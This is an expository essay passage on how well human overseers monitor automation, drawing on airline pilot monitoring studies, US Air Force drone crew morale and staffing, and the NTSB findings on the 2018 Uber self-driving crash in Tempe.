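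It therefore suggested specific procedures to go with the title. For example, both pilots should watch the instruments during the last 1,000 feet of a climb or descent, and should leave non-essential tasks for quiet periods. When changing the automation's settings in flight, a pilot should confirm the entry with the other pilot, activate it, monitor the displayed mode and intervene if necessary. One airline had dropped a required passenger announcement at 10,000 feet because it distracted a pilot at a busy moment. These changes make monitoring easier even for pilots who are indifferent to the new title.

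Airlines adopted the idea unevenly. *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles* (2015), from the aviation trade publication AIN, covers a safety alert that the FAA issued after finding that manuals still did not always define the two roles clearly. The FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017) repeated this finding and recommended training in skills such as recognising when a colleague is overloaded, managing distractions and intervening. It also listed a lack of feedback as an obstacle, because pilots often do not know that their monitoring has got worse. The British machine operators had also lacked feedback when extra responsibility failed to improve their performance.

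There is little evidence that the new name improved monitoring. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports what Berman, an airline pilot, saw from the cockpit's spare seat on 60 ordinary flights, after many airlines had adopted the new name. Berman recorded 899 departures from procedure, of which 391 were in monitoring, or about 6.5 per flight. The most common monitoring departure was a late or missing call at 1,000 feet before the assigned altitude. Crews caught and then corrected or discussed only 18% of all 899 departures. But nobody had made the same count before the renaming, so these figures cannot show whether monitoring had improved. The pilots also knew that Berman was watching, and Berman, the only observer, had to judge where they were looking from the direction of their heads.

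More recent guidance relies less on pilots' effort. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, conclude that no pilot can sustain attention throughout a duty period and that telling pilots to stay vigilant will not help. They describe good monitoring as understanding the situation, in which a pilot predicts what an instrument should show, checks it and investigates any surprise. They favour training that cycles through teaching a concept, briefing the crew, flying a simulation and discussing it afterwards. They also found that the pilot monitoring tends to look at much the same things as the pilot flying, though ideally the two would complement each other. Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020) presented the same message to the pilots' union in a talk, *Monitoring for Flight Path Management*, with slides headed "Monitoring is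 Not . . . Vigilance" and "Monitoring is Not . . . Effort".

A draft of the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) treats monitoring as part of managing the flight path, alongside flying by hand and managing the automation. *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring*, a leaflet from the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), offers pilots five tools and describes the task as including interpreting information and intervening. Pilots' organisations are presenting monitoring as one of the occupation's own skills, much as librarians redefined their expertise after search engines arrived.

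### Does status protect pilots?

Someone who believes that identity protects vigilance could answer that these lapses are minor and accidents are rare. Pilots have kept much of what other overseers lose, including regular turns at flying, skill checks, the authority to take over and a colleague who sees how they work. Dismukes and Berman partly support this view. They estimate that crews departed from procedure in well under 1% of the cases where they could have. On the flights whose consequences they assessed, 89% of the departures had no discernible effect beyond a small loss of protection.

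However, a low accident rate is weak evidence of good monitoring. If a pilot misses the call at 1,000 feet, a correctly set autopilot will still level the aircraft, and nobody will find out whether the pilot would have caught a wrong setting. When several safeguards overlap, one can weaken considerably before accidents become more common. The weakness tends to show up in accident investigations. Dismukes and Berman cite an NTSB study that found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of major airline accidents attributed to crew error over 12 years.

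Rank within the cockpit may matter more than the prestige of the occupation. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's departures from procedure, while first officers caught 12.1%. Dismukes and Berman suggest that first officers may worry about creating tension by pointing out small errors. If so, some first officers noticed the problem and kept quiet, which would reflect their threshold for speaking up, not their attention. Captains also tend to have more experience, so they may have noticed more. The FAA's 2017 guidance reduces the need for first officers to weigh the social consequences of intervening. It recommends that airlines specify when the monitoring pilot should take control, for instance after the flying pilot has failed to respond to two challenges.

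The evidence on pilots shows that high status is not enough to prevent lapses, but status may still have an effect. Nobody has asked people in a less esteemed occupation to make the same altitude calls with the same training, and they might miss more than a quarter of them. Comparing pilots with plant operators would not isolate the effect of status, because the two groups also differ in selection, pay, feedback and personal danger. Pilots whom the US Air Force reassigned from cockpits to drones offer a fairer comparison, although they lost the physical experience of flight as well as some of its prestige.

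## Drone crews in the United States Air Force

For most US Air Force drones, a small crew overseas handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission over an electronic link. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a Government Accountability Office report, describes the US-based crew as a pilot, usually an officer, and an enlisted sensor operator who controls the cameras. *Stress and Dissatisfaction in the Air Force's Remotely Piloted Aircraft Community*, a RAND Corporation report by Hardison, Aharoni and colleagues (2017), adds a third member, an intelligence specialist who passes information between the crew and the troops they support.

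*Facets of Occupational Burnout* (Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas, 2011) lists the crew's duties. The sensor operator tells valid targets from invalid ones, guides weapons with a laser and keeps the camera on the target afterwards to assess the damage. The pilot takes manual control to position the aircraft for a strike, avoid bad weather or deal with a system failure, while automation handles other parts of the flight. The crew oversee a partly automated aircraft, but much of their attention goes to people on the ground, so they are a better test of vigilance than of automation complacency.

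The Air Force measures drone operations in combat lines, each of which keeps a drone over a region almost round the clock. The number of lines rose from 33 in 2008 to 60 in 2015. Hardison and colleagues cite an Air Force figure of more than 900 flying hours a year for a drone pilot, compared with 250 for a fighter pilot. At the bases that GAO visited in 2019, crews rotated between day, evening and night shifts every five to eight weeks. One participant in GAO's focus groups described colleagues flying for 8 to 12 hours at a time.

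Much of this time is uneventful. As the war in Afghanistan wound down, a member of one of RAND's focus groups complained of "burning holes in the sky, doing very little". But crews may watch a person's family and friends for a long time before a strike, watch the family grieve afterwards, and then go home to their own families at the end of the shift. A participant in a GAO study said that F-16 pilots drop their bombs and leave, while a drone crew stays and sees the bodies.

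### Pilots taken out of the cockpit

Until 2009, every Air Force drone pilot was a pilot of crewed aircraft on a supposedly temporary assignment. As demand for drones grew, the Air Force lengthened these assignments and then extended them indefinitely. GAO reported in 2014 that some pilots had been flying drones for over six years, although officers usually change assignments after three or four. From 2009, the Air Force also sent some new graduates of its pilot school straight to drones. Many of these pilots had no choice, according to Ouma and colleagues, and few could count on returning to crewed aircraft.

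Some of the drone crews' colleagues looked down on the job. A participant in RAND's focus groups said that fighter pilots went out of their way to call drone pilots "operators and not pilots". Air Force officials, a unit commander and pilots in some of GAO's ten focus groups also described a stigma, which they attributed partly to drone pilots not being on board the aircraft. The stigma was hard to counter because the Air Force often had to keep secret what the crews had done. In fiscal 2013, the Air Force recruited 110 specialist drone pilots against a goal of 179.

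Drone pilots also had a lower promotion rate than pilots of crewed aircraft at 21 of 24 promotion boards between 2006 and 2013. At nine of these, they had the lowest rate of any career field that GAO compared. Eight of the 24 boards considered fewer than ten drone pilots, so one or two decisions could change the rate a lot, but the overall pattern is clear. Promotion mattered for job security as well as prestige, because the Air Force can dismiss officers whom its boards repeatedly pass over.

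However, the low rates may reflect who went to drones rather than what happened to them there. Squadron commanders chose which pilots to send, and most sent their less skilled ones, who had tended to do worse on flight-safety evaluations than those who stayed in crewed aircraft. This makes it harder to use drone crews to study status loss, because if former cockpit pilots had missed more on drones, they might have missed more anywhere. The selection itself also lowered the status of drone pilots, because once people know that commanders send their weaker pilots to drones, a good pilot who goes there will seem weak too.

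A dispute over a medal made the crews' low standing public. In February 2013, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal, for people such as drone and cyber operators whose work affected combat from a distance. It ranked above the Bronze Star, which troops can earn for bravery under fire. Veterans' groups and members of Congress objected, and critics mocked it as the "Nintendo medal". In April, Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, replaced it with a plan for a device to attach to existing medals. The Pentagon introduced an "R" device, for remote, in January 2016. Many critics accepted that drone crews deserved recognition and objected only to ranking the medal above awards for physical courage. Even so, a drone pilot who followed the dispute would have learned that many other service members did not consider the job equal to theirs.

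### A separate career and better promotion prospects

In 2010 the Air Force created a career field for officers who train only on drones. They made up 18% of drone pilots in December 2013 and 64% six years later. These officers had no career in crewed aircraft to give up, but they could still suffer from the job's low reputation.

Promotion rates then improved. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) found that drone pilots had been promoted at about the same rate as other pilots since 2013. On eight of ten boards for promotion to major or lieutenant colonel, their rate was within ten percentage points of those of other types of pilot. In 2017, for example, 15 of 20 eligible drone pilots (75%) became lieutenant colonels, compared with 83% of fighter pilots and 72% of pilots of transport and tanker aircraft. Drone pilots were still less likely to be promoted to colonel, but very few were eligible.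 In 2016, one of five was promoted, compared with 32 of 51 fighter pilots.

Air Force officials thought the main reason was that the new career field had produced stronger candidates. This can be only part of the explanation. Officers usually come up for promotion to major after about ten years, so someone who joined the Air Force as a drone pilot in 2010 would not normally have been a candidate for lieutenant colonel by 2017. Some of the stronger candidates may have transferred from other careers. From 2008, the Secretary of the Air Force also told promotion boards to consider the importance of drone pilots' work and to make allowance for gaps in their records. In 2012, the Air Force reserved 46 places for drone pilots at its residential staff schools, because attendance was one of the two factors most strongly associated with promotion. These measures could help drone pilots win promotion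 without improving fighter squadrons' opinion of them.

From 2015, the Air Force worked on more than 140 further initiatives to improve life in drone units. Some were mainly about recognition. The Air Force changed the squadrons' designation from "Reconnaissance" to "Attack", created a medal for people who operate and support drones, and let crews log combat time when their aircraft was in hostile airspace. Others concerned shifts, childcare, housing and medical care. GAO found that the Air Force had marked several of these as complete when they were not. For example, one called for crews to change shifts only every four to six months, but they were still changing every five to eight weeks.

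### Who stayed

If moving from crewed aircraft to drones made pilots want to leave, the pilots who had moved should have been harder to keep than those who had trained only on drones. GAO compared how often each group accepted a bonus of up to $35,000 a year for agreeing to serve longer.

| Fiscal year | Pilots with experience in crewed aircraft | Pilots without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55% | 47% |
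| 2017 | 66% | 63% |
| 2018 | 71% | 55% |
| 2019 | 75% | 53% |

The former cockpit pilots accepted more often in every year, and by 2019 the gap was 22 percentage points. A simple theory of status loss predicts the opposite. The result is more surprising because airlines value experience in crewed aircraft, so these pilots probably had better alternatives.

Status loss could still play a role, because the bonus data have several other possible explanations. The pilots who most resented drones may already have left the Air Force or returned to the cockpit, so the Air Force may have offered the bonus to those who had adjusted. Former cockpit pilots also tend to be older. A US military pension normally requires 20 years of service, so a pilot with 12 years has a stronger reason to stay than one with seven. Accepting the bonus is also an imperfect measure of who stays, because some pilots decline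 it to keep their options open but remain in the Air Force. In 2016, the two groups were not eligible for the same type of bonus.

RAND's data also show no sign that the drone pilots who had lost the most status, those who came from other flying careers, were the most burned out. In Air Combat Command, which runs the larger of the two drone forces RAND studied, 25% of these pilots had scores that indicated burnout, compared with 38% of those who had trained only for drones. The groups were very small, so the difference could be due to chance.

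Sensor operators allow a different comparison because they were never pilots and their pay changed. In 2016, they re-enlisted at rates 16 to 22 percentage points below the average for enlisted aircrew. The Air Force began giving them special duty pay in November 2017 and offering them re-enlistment bonuses in October 2018.

| Re-enlistment rate | 2016 | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2019, to May |
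|---|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 44% | 42% | 56% | 64% |
| Second term | 54% | 60% | 80% | 79% |
| Later terms | 74% | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The evidence that pay improved retention is strongest for operators in their first term. Their reenlistment rate was flat before the incentives and then rose by 22 percentage points in two years. Among operators in later terms, almost all the improvement came before the incentives. The incentives also coincided with other Air Force initiatives, including some on recognition, so even the first-term figures do not isolate the effect of pay. Senior sensor operators told GAO that the bonuses were too small to affect their decisions. This is plausible, because the Air Force believed that contractors were offering experienced operators salaries of more than $100,000.

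### Burnout, shifts and staffing

Ouma and colleagues surveyed 426 pilots and sensor operators, of whom 296 were on active duty and 130 were in the National Guard or Reserve. They used a standard questionnaire that measures emotional exhaustion, cynicism (indifference to the work or a loss of enthusiasm for it) and professional efficacy (a sense of doing the work well).

Among active-duty respondents, 26% had high emotional exhaustion and 16% had high cynicism, compared with 14% and 7% in the Guard and Reserve. The two groups did not differ in professional efficacy, and both felt that their work made a real contribution. So most respondents, even when exhausted, kept the part of occupational identity that comes from being good at something useful.

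The crews blamed their stress mostly on working conditions, such as long hours, shift changes and having to switch between combat and family life every day, and less on exposure to combat. About half of each group attributed a moderate to large amount of their stress to shift work.

Active-duty crews had more burnout than Guard and Reserve crews, although both groups flew the same types of aircraft and blamed shift work about equally often. Active-duty crews also worried about their careers, their future assignments and where they had to live. These concerns, which are close to identity and status, could explain some of the extra burnout. But active-duty crews also worked longer hours and were much younger. Most were 30 or under, while about half of the Guard and Reserve respondents were over 40.

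RAND's researchers took a more open-ended approach. They held 28 focus groups with 186 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff at three bases. They began by asking everyone to write down the best and worst things about the job, so people could give their own views before hearing anyone else's.

| Share who mentioned it in writing | Special Operations Command | Air Combat Command |
|---|---|---|
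| Too few people for the work | 83% | 76% |
| Location of the base | 69% | 60% |
| Shifts and schedules | 55% | 57% |
| Lack of support or understanding from others | 20% | 19% |
| Rewarding mission | 68% | 50% |

Far more people wrote about staffing than about others not understanding their work, but respect came up repeatedly once they started talking. When asked directly, most agreed that others in the Air Force did not understand how important their work was, with an average answer of around four on a scale of one to five. Participants may have cared less about respect than about staffing, or they may have found staffing easier to complain about. Either way, a survey that asked only about respect would have been misleading about what bothered them most.

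About a third of RAND's participants had scores indicating burnout, and over a third showed no sign of it. These results look worse than Ouma's, but the two studies used different questionnaires, so comparing them cannot show whether burnout had increased.

The shortage of pilots helps explain why staffing dominated. The Air Force's rule was ten pilots for each combat line. Keeping one pilot at the controls around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about 17 hours for each of ten pilots. Units often had 7 to 8.5 pilots per line, and sometimes only six. With six, each pilot has to spend 28 hours a week at the controls, before any briefings, paperwork, training or leave. Air Force officials told GAO that even ten was probably too few, because the study behind the rule had left out important tasks.

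The Air Force tried to reduce the strain. It cut combat lines from 65 to 60 in 2015, and in 2017 it approved a policy of giving units regular periods away from combat, which it planned to implement fully by fiscal 2024. It also trained more pilots, but the number of positions grew about as fast. The pilot shortage was 22% in August 2015 and 20% in September 2019. The shortage of sensor operators grew from less than 10% in fiscal 2016 to 28% in September 2019.

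The redesign can be treated as a natural experiment. Between 2013 and 2019, drone pilots gained a career of their own and better promotion prospects, but the staffing gap hardly changed. If low status had been the main cause of their discontent, complaints should have fallen considerably. Instead, the 14 focus groups that GAO held in 2019 raised much the same complaints as the ten it had held for its 2014 report. Participants in 12 of the 14 said it was hard to get enough sleep, and participants in 13 said shift work had harmed their family or social life. The comparison is rough, because nobody gave the same questionnaire to similar crews before and after the changes, and status might have affected morale in ways these discussions did not pick up.

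The later focus groups also suggest that combat exposure matters more than Ouma's survey indicates. In 13 of the 14 groups, participants said that witnessing or causing violence had a negative psychological effect. Both findings can be true, because combat exposure can seriously harm some people without being the most common source of stress.

Stress and burnout are also different from mental illness. In 2013, Otto and Webber compared the medical records of Air Force pilots and found no significant difference in mental-health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft after adjusting for factors such as age and previous deployments. Medical records can miss a lot of mental illness among pilots, because those who report symptoms may have to stop flying. But this applies to both groups, so it does not obviously explain why they looked similar.

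### How well the crews watch

GAO's audits, RAND's focus groups and Ouma's survey measured morale, staffing and retention, but did not compare missed targets, mistaken identifications or crashes between crews with high and low morale. Ouma and colleagues say it "stands to reason" that burnout worsens performance, and Hardison and colleagues cite research from other workplaces that associates stress with mistakes. Both claims are plausible, but the 16% of active-duty crew members with high cynicism may have watched their screens as carefully as everyone else.

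There is better evidence that a lack of training affected the work. In fiscal 2013, one unit flew about 19,600 hours in combat and only 940 in training. A unit commander told GAO that the battlefield commanders the unit supported had pointed out that its pilots needed training. This is only one commander's report, but the complaint about performance came from people who depended on the crews. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) found that both the Army and the Air Force had trouble making sure drone pilots completed their required training. By 2019, an instructor shortage had led the Air Force to suspend about 15% of the course at its main drone training unit.

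Drone crews were constantly at the controls, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators lost skills because they had too little to do. But the crews flew only the missions that commanders currently wanted. RAND's participants generally felt well trained for their present duties but worried about being unprepared for other kinds of mission. More respect would not have helped prepare them unless it came with time to practise.

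Tiredness is another likely cause of poor watching, and strong commitment to the job may make it worse. Crew members are supposed to report when they have not had enough rest, and they must then stop flying until they have. Health officials at one base said that crews often did not report their rest accurately. Participants in one focus group agreed, saying they did not want to affect the mission or leave their colleagues with more work. Overseers with high morale could therefore perform worse than their attitude suggests if their employer has too few people to let them rest.

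Boredom can also cause lapses in people who have no grievance about status. In an experiment published in 2013, Mary Cummings and colleagues had volunteers supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. None of the volunteers had lost a flying job or been passed over for promotion. The software did most of the work and needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the version. On average, the volunteers spent almost half of the session distracted.

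But distraction did not always lead to poor results. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it, apparently because they returned to the screen at regular intervals and did just enough to help the software. The airline pilots in Casner and Schooler's study similarly let their minds wander more while waiting for a controller's instruction. This strategy works if the important events are predictable or can wait a few minutes, but a sensor operator following a person through a crowd could lose the target in seconds.

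The volunteers in the simulation also had less to do than a real Reaper crew, though the real job has been getting closer to the simulation. The Air Force has since introduced automatic take-off and landing for the Reaper, which mainly affects the crews overseas. If it later has one crew supervise several aircraft, the crew at home will also spend less time flying and more time waiting.

Unlike the volunteers, who worked alone, the pilot, sensor operator and intelligence specialist in a real crew work together. Senior officers elsewhere may be watching the same video live, and can replay it later if something goes wrong. RAND's participants found this scrutiny stressful, and some felt that the units they supported were micromanaging them. The scrutiny probably also makes it harder for crew members to stop paying attention, whatever they think of the job.

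## The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash

Like members of a drone crew, Uber's test drivers used to have a colleague who could notice if they stopped watching. In the autumn of 2017, the company began sending them out alone. On 18 March 2018, one of its self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

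A camera recorded where Vasquez was looking, so the evidence on attention is unusually direct. The case also does not easily fit any theory that blames poor oversight on lost status, because many of Uber's operators gained status when they took the job.

### Who did the job

Many of the operators Uber hired in Arizona had been cleaners, delivery drivers or ordinary Uber drivers, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). The job paid about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits, a middle-class income in the area. Operators also got free meals and could take breaks when they needed them. One operator, Flavio Beltran, recalled "a very huge sense of pride" at being part of history.

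Vasquez, who was 44 at the time of the crash, had started the job in June 2017. Her earlier jobs included moderating Facebook posts, tweeting about television shows and driving for Uber and Lyft. The manager who oversaw training in Tempe remembered her taking it so seriously that she seemed stressed. She earned a bonus for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the criteria for this bonus as professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures how well an operator watches the road.

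Uber called its safety drivers "vehicle operators". Their training lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course where motorised dummies simulated jaywalkers. Operators learned to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake while the car drove itself.

The work was repetitive. On the night of the crash, Vasquez was on an 11.2-mile loop that took about 23 minutes. She had completed it 73 times with the car in control, which at that pace is about 28 hours on the same streets. Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times.

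### From two operators to one

At first, two operators rode in each car. The one in the driver's seat called out obstacles and road signs, and the one in the passenger seat used a laptop to check whether the system had detected them. In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a dashboard tablet and gave both jobs to one person. The company told the NTSB that the change let it put more cars on the road. Some employees heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, although Uber denied that cost was a factor. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car.

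Operators told Wired that they found it harder to leave their phones alone when no one else was in the car. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing as the car drove on, which he did not remember. Beltran, who had designed the office poster warning operators not to pick up their phones, photographed an aircraft's trail from his car. Uber fired both men, who said they would not have taken the pictures with a second person in the car.

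Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and fired nine. There were probably more violations, because supervisors checked the videos infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Pride in the job did not keep every operator off the phone. Operators also said it had been easier to concentrate when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes, which is consistent with automation complacency being part of the problem.

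Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain that operators were poorly trained and to urge the company to put a second person back in each car.

### The seconds before the crash

Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the car had asked her to take over only once, for a few seconds.

| Time before impact | What happened |
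|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead, and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The car comes out of a curve, and Herzberg is now where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognises an imminent collision but holds off braking for one second |
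| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez begins to steer left |
| Impact | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The system switched between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

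The one-second delay in braking was supposed to prevent false alarms and give the operator time to take over. Even after the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could avoid the collision altogether. Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking in self-driving mode, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

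The alert came far too late for anyone to respond, so Vasquez could have prevented the crash only by watching the road without being prompted. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react. Investigators who visited at night found the road much better lit than it looks in the car's video.

Vasquez looked down towards the console for almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34% of the time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one loop earlier, on the same stretch of road as the crash. Records from a streaming service showed that her personal phone was playing a television show throughout the trip.

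### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. The self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no background in safety. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

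The report calls Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This explains only part of her behaviour, because complacency alone would not make her start a television show, and the NTSB also describes her 26.5-second look as deliberate. She may have trusted the car, felt bored or expected that nobody would check. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had the power to stop the car and could have seen the danger, so she lacked either self-control or fitting intentions. The glance data cannot show which. Long, uneventful watches also distracted the volunteers in the drone simulation, who were not subject to a phone policy.

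The NTSB asked the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, to require companies to submit safety reports before testing and to evaluate whether the companies monitor operators' engagement adequately. It asked Arizona to require companies to explain in an application how they would deal with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish building a formal safety management system. Under these recommendations, companies would have to control the risk of inattention rather than rely on operators' willpower.

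### Vasquez's account and the court case

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been looking at Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said, according to Gizmodo, that she was only listening to the show while checking company messages on another device. If so, she was neglecting one part of her job for another, much as airline pilots miss altitude calls while answering a controller. The NTSB, however, attributed the distraction to her personal phone.

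Her other remarks show attachment to the job and do not suggest that she resented it. She told Wired that starting the job felt like "starting over again" and that she liked working alone. When a police officer asked whether she was the driver, she answered, "I'm the operator." That night she also worried that the crash would set back the whole industry. The videos show that she took her eyes off the road despite this attachment.

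In March 2019, a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further, as Fortune (2019) reported. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and she faced four to eight years in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, explains that the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

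The same article asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when an automated car fails. Nobody could have responded to the alert in 0.2 seconds, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road continuously, and the NTSB estimated that doing so would have given her enough time to respond. A fairer objection is that her employer asked her to do something people do badly, alone and at night, with little chance that anyone would notice if she stopped.

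### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human in an automated system can take the blame for a failure even when that person had limited control over what the system did. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

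Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so operators relied on a misleading reading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The poor displays, and the managers' decision to keep running a plant with a recurring blockage, got less attention.

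In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people on board. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish also points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can officially fail.

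Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned.

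The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument in some respects. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against Vasquez. She faced prison, though she had not chosen to remove the second operator, disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking or leave the videos of operators unreviewed. However, Elish wrote before the NTSB published its final report, and that report makes it harder to describe Vasquez as having little control. She could probably have prevented the death by doing her job. Uber also faced some consequences, as it settled with Herzberg's family, lost permission to test in Arizona and received much of the NTSB's criticism. Elish's argument is strongest on criminal liability, since Vasquez was the only one of several contributors to be charged.

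### Being answerable and being blamed

One argument for prosecuting an overseer is that it will make others watch more carefully. Psychologists have tested whether accountability improves how people use automated aids, although Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, notes that little such research exists. The kind of accountability they tested is quite different from prosecution.

In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simplified flight simulation with an automated aid that was usually right. Students made an error of omission if they missed a problem that the aid had failed to report, and an error of commission if they followed advice from the aid that the instruments contradicted. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance afterwards, and others that they would have to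 justify their accuracy, their response times or their performance on a separate tracking task. A comparison group did not have to justify anything.

Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had already found less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for either. Being accountable for speed or tracking did not help in the same way, so it matters what an employer holds overseers accountable for. Uber's leaders were pressing operators to "crush miles", which rewards distance rather than catching faults.

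*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated task of telling enemies from friends, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The results are encouraging, but the sessions were short and the aids failed often, whereas an operator may drive the same loop for weeks before anything serious happens.

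When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in a simulator, it had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. Perhaps the experimenters' instructions added little to the responsibility many pilots already felt.

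This is some of the most direct evidence that how overseers see their role is related to the errors they make. But it is only a correlation, which the researchers found after the experiment failed to produce the expected effect. Careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more often, without the feeling causing the checking.

Accountability of this kind begins before the work and covers all of it, including the parts that go well, while blame usually comes only after a rare disaster. Suppose an operator looks at a phone on every shift and supervisors watch the video of one shift in ten, chosen at random. They have a 52% chance of discovering the habit within seven shifts, when they can still correct it. If they watch the video only after a crash, the operator could continue for years and take each safe trip as evidence that the habit is harmless.

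Uber could have used its dash cameras to check on operators regularly. Operators inspected the cameras before each trip, so Vasquez must have known that one was filming her. But investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash. One supervisor told Wired that managers did not want operators to think they were "spying on them". The managers may have meant this as respect, but it left operators without feedback on the most important part of their job. Firing Caplinger may also have made things worse by giving other operators a reason not to report their own lapses.

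Even well-designed accountability has limits. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) explain that people who must justify how they reached a decision often weigh the information more thoroughly. The researchers suspected, however, that this could harm judgements that depend on remembering earlier cases. Thoroughness is useful to someone assessing a document, but a safety driver must be looking at the road to have any information to weigh.

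### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash and laid off its Tempe operators in May 2018. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it had redesigned the job.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Title | Vehicle operator | Mission specialist |
| Limit on driving time | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2 |
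| Camera facing the operator | Supervisors rarely watched the video | Chimes if the operator looks away for several seconds and alerts a supervisor |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off in self-driving mode | On |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

The person in the driver's seat now only had to watch the road and take over when necessary, while the second person recorded events and also kept watch. New operators received at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before operating a car, including training on distraction and on communicating with their partner. They signed the phone policy as a separate document, whereas it had previously been part of a longer booklet. Any employee could ask the company to suspend testing over a safety concern.

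"Mission specialist" sounds more important than "vehicle operator", but the new title came with so many practical changes that nobody could measure its effect. The NTSB said only that adding a second operator and live monitoring "begins to address" the problems with supervision, and it reported no new glance data to compare with the old. A lower crash rate would not have shown the title's effect either, because a less attentive operator can still stop in time at a lower speed. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph.

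### Robotaxi monitors and remote assistants

When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat instead of the driver's seat. The monitor could stop the car but could not easily reach the steering wheel or pedals. This job still depends on watching for rare mistakes, and the monitor has fewer ways to correct them than Vasquez had.

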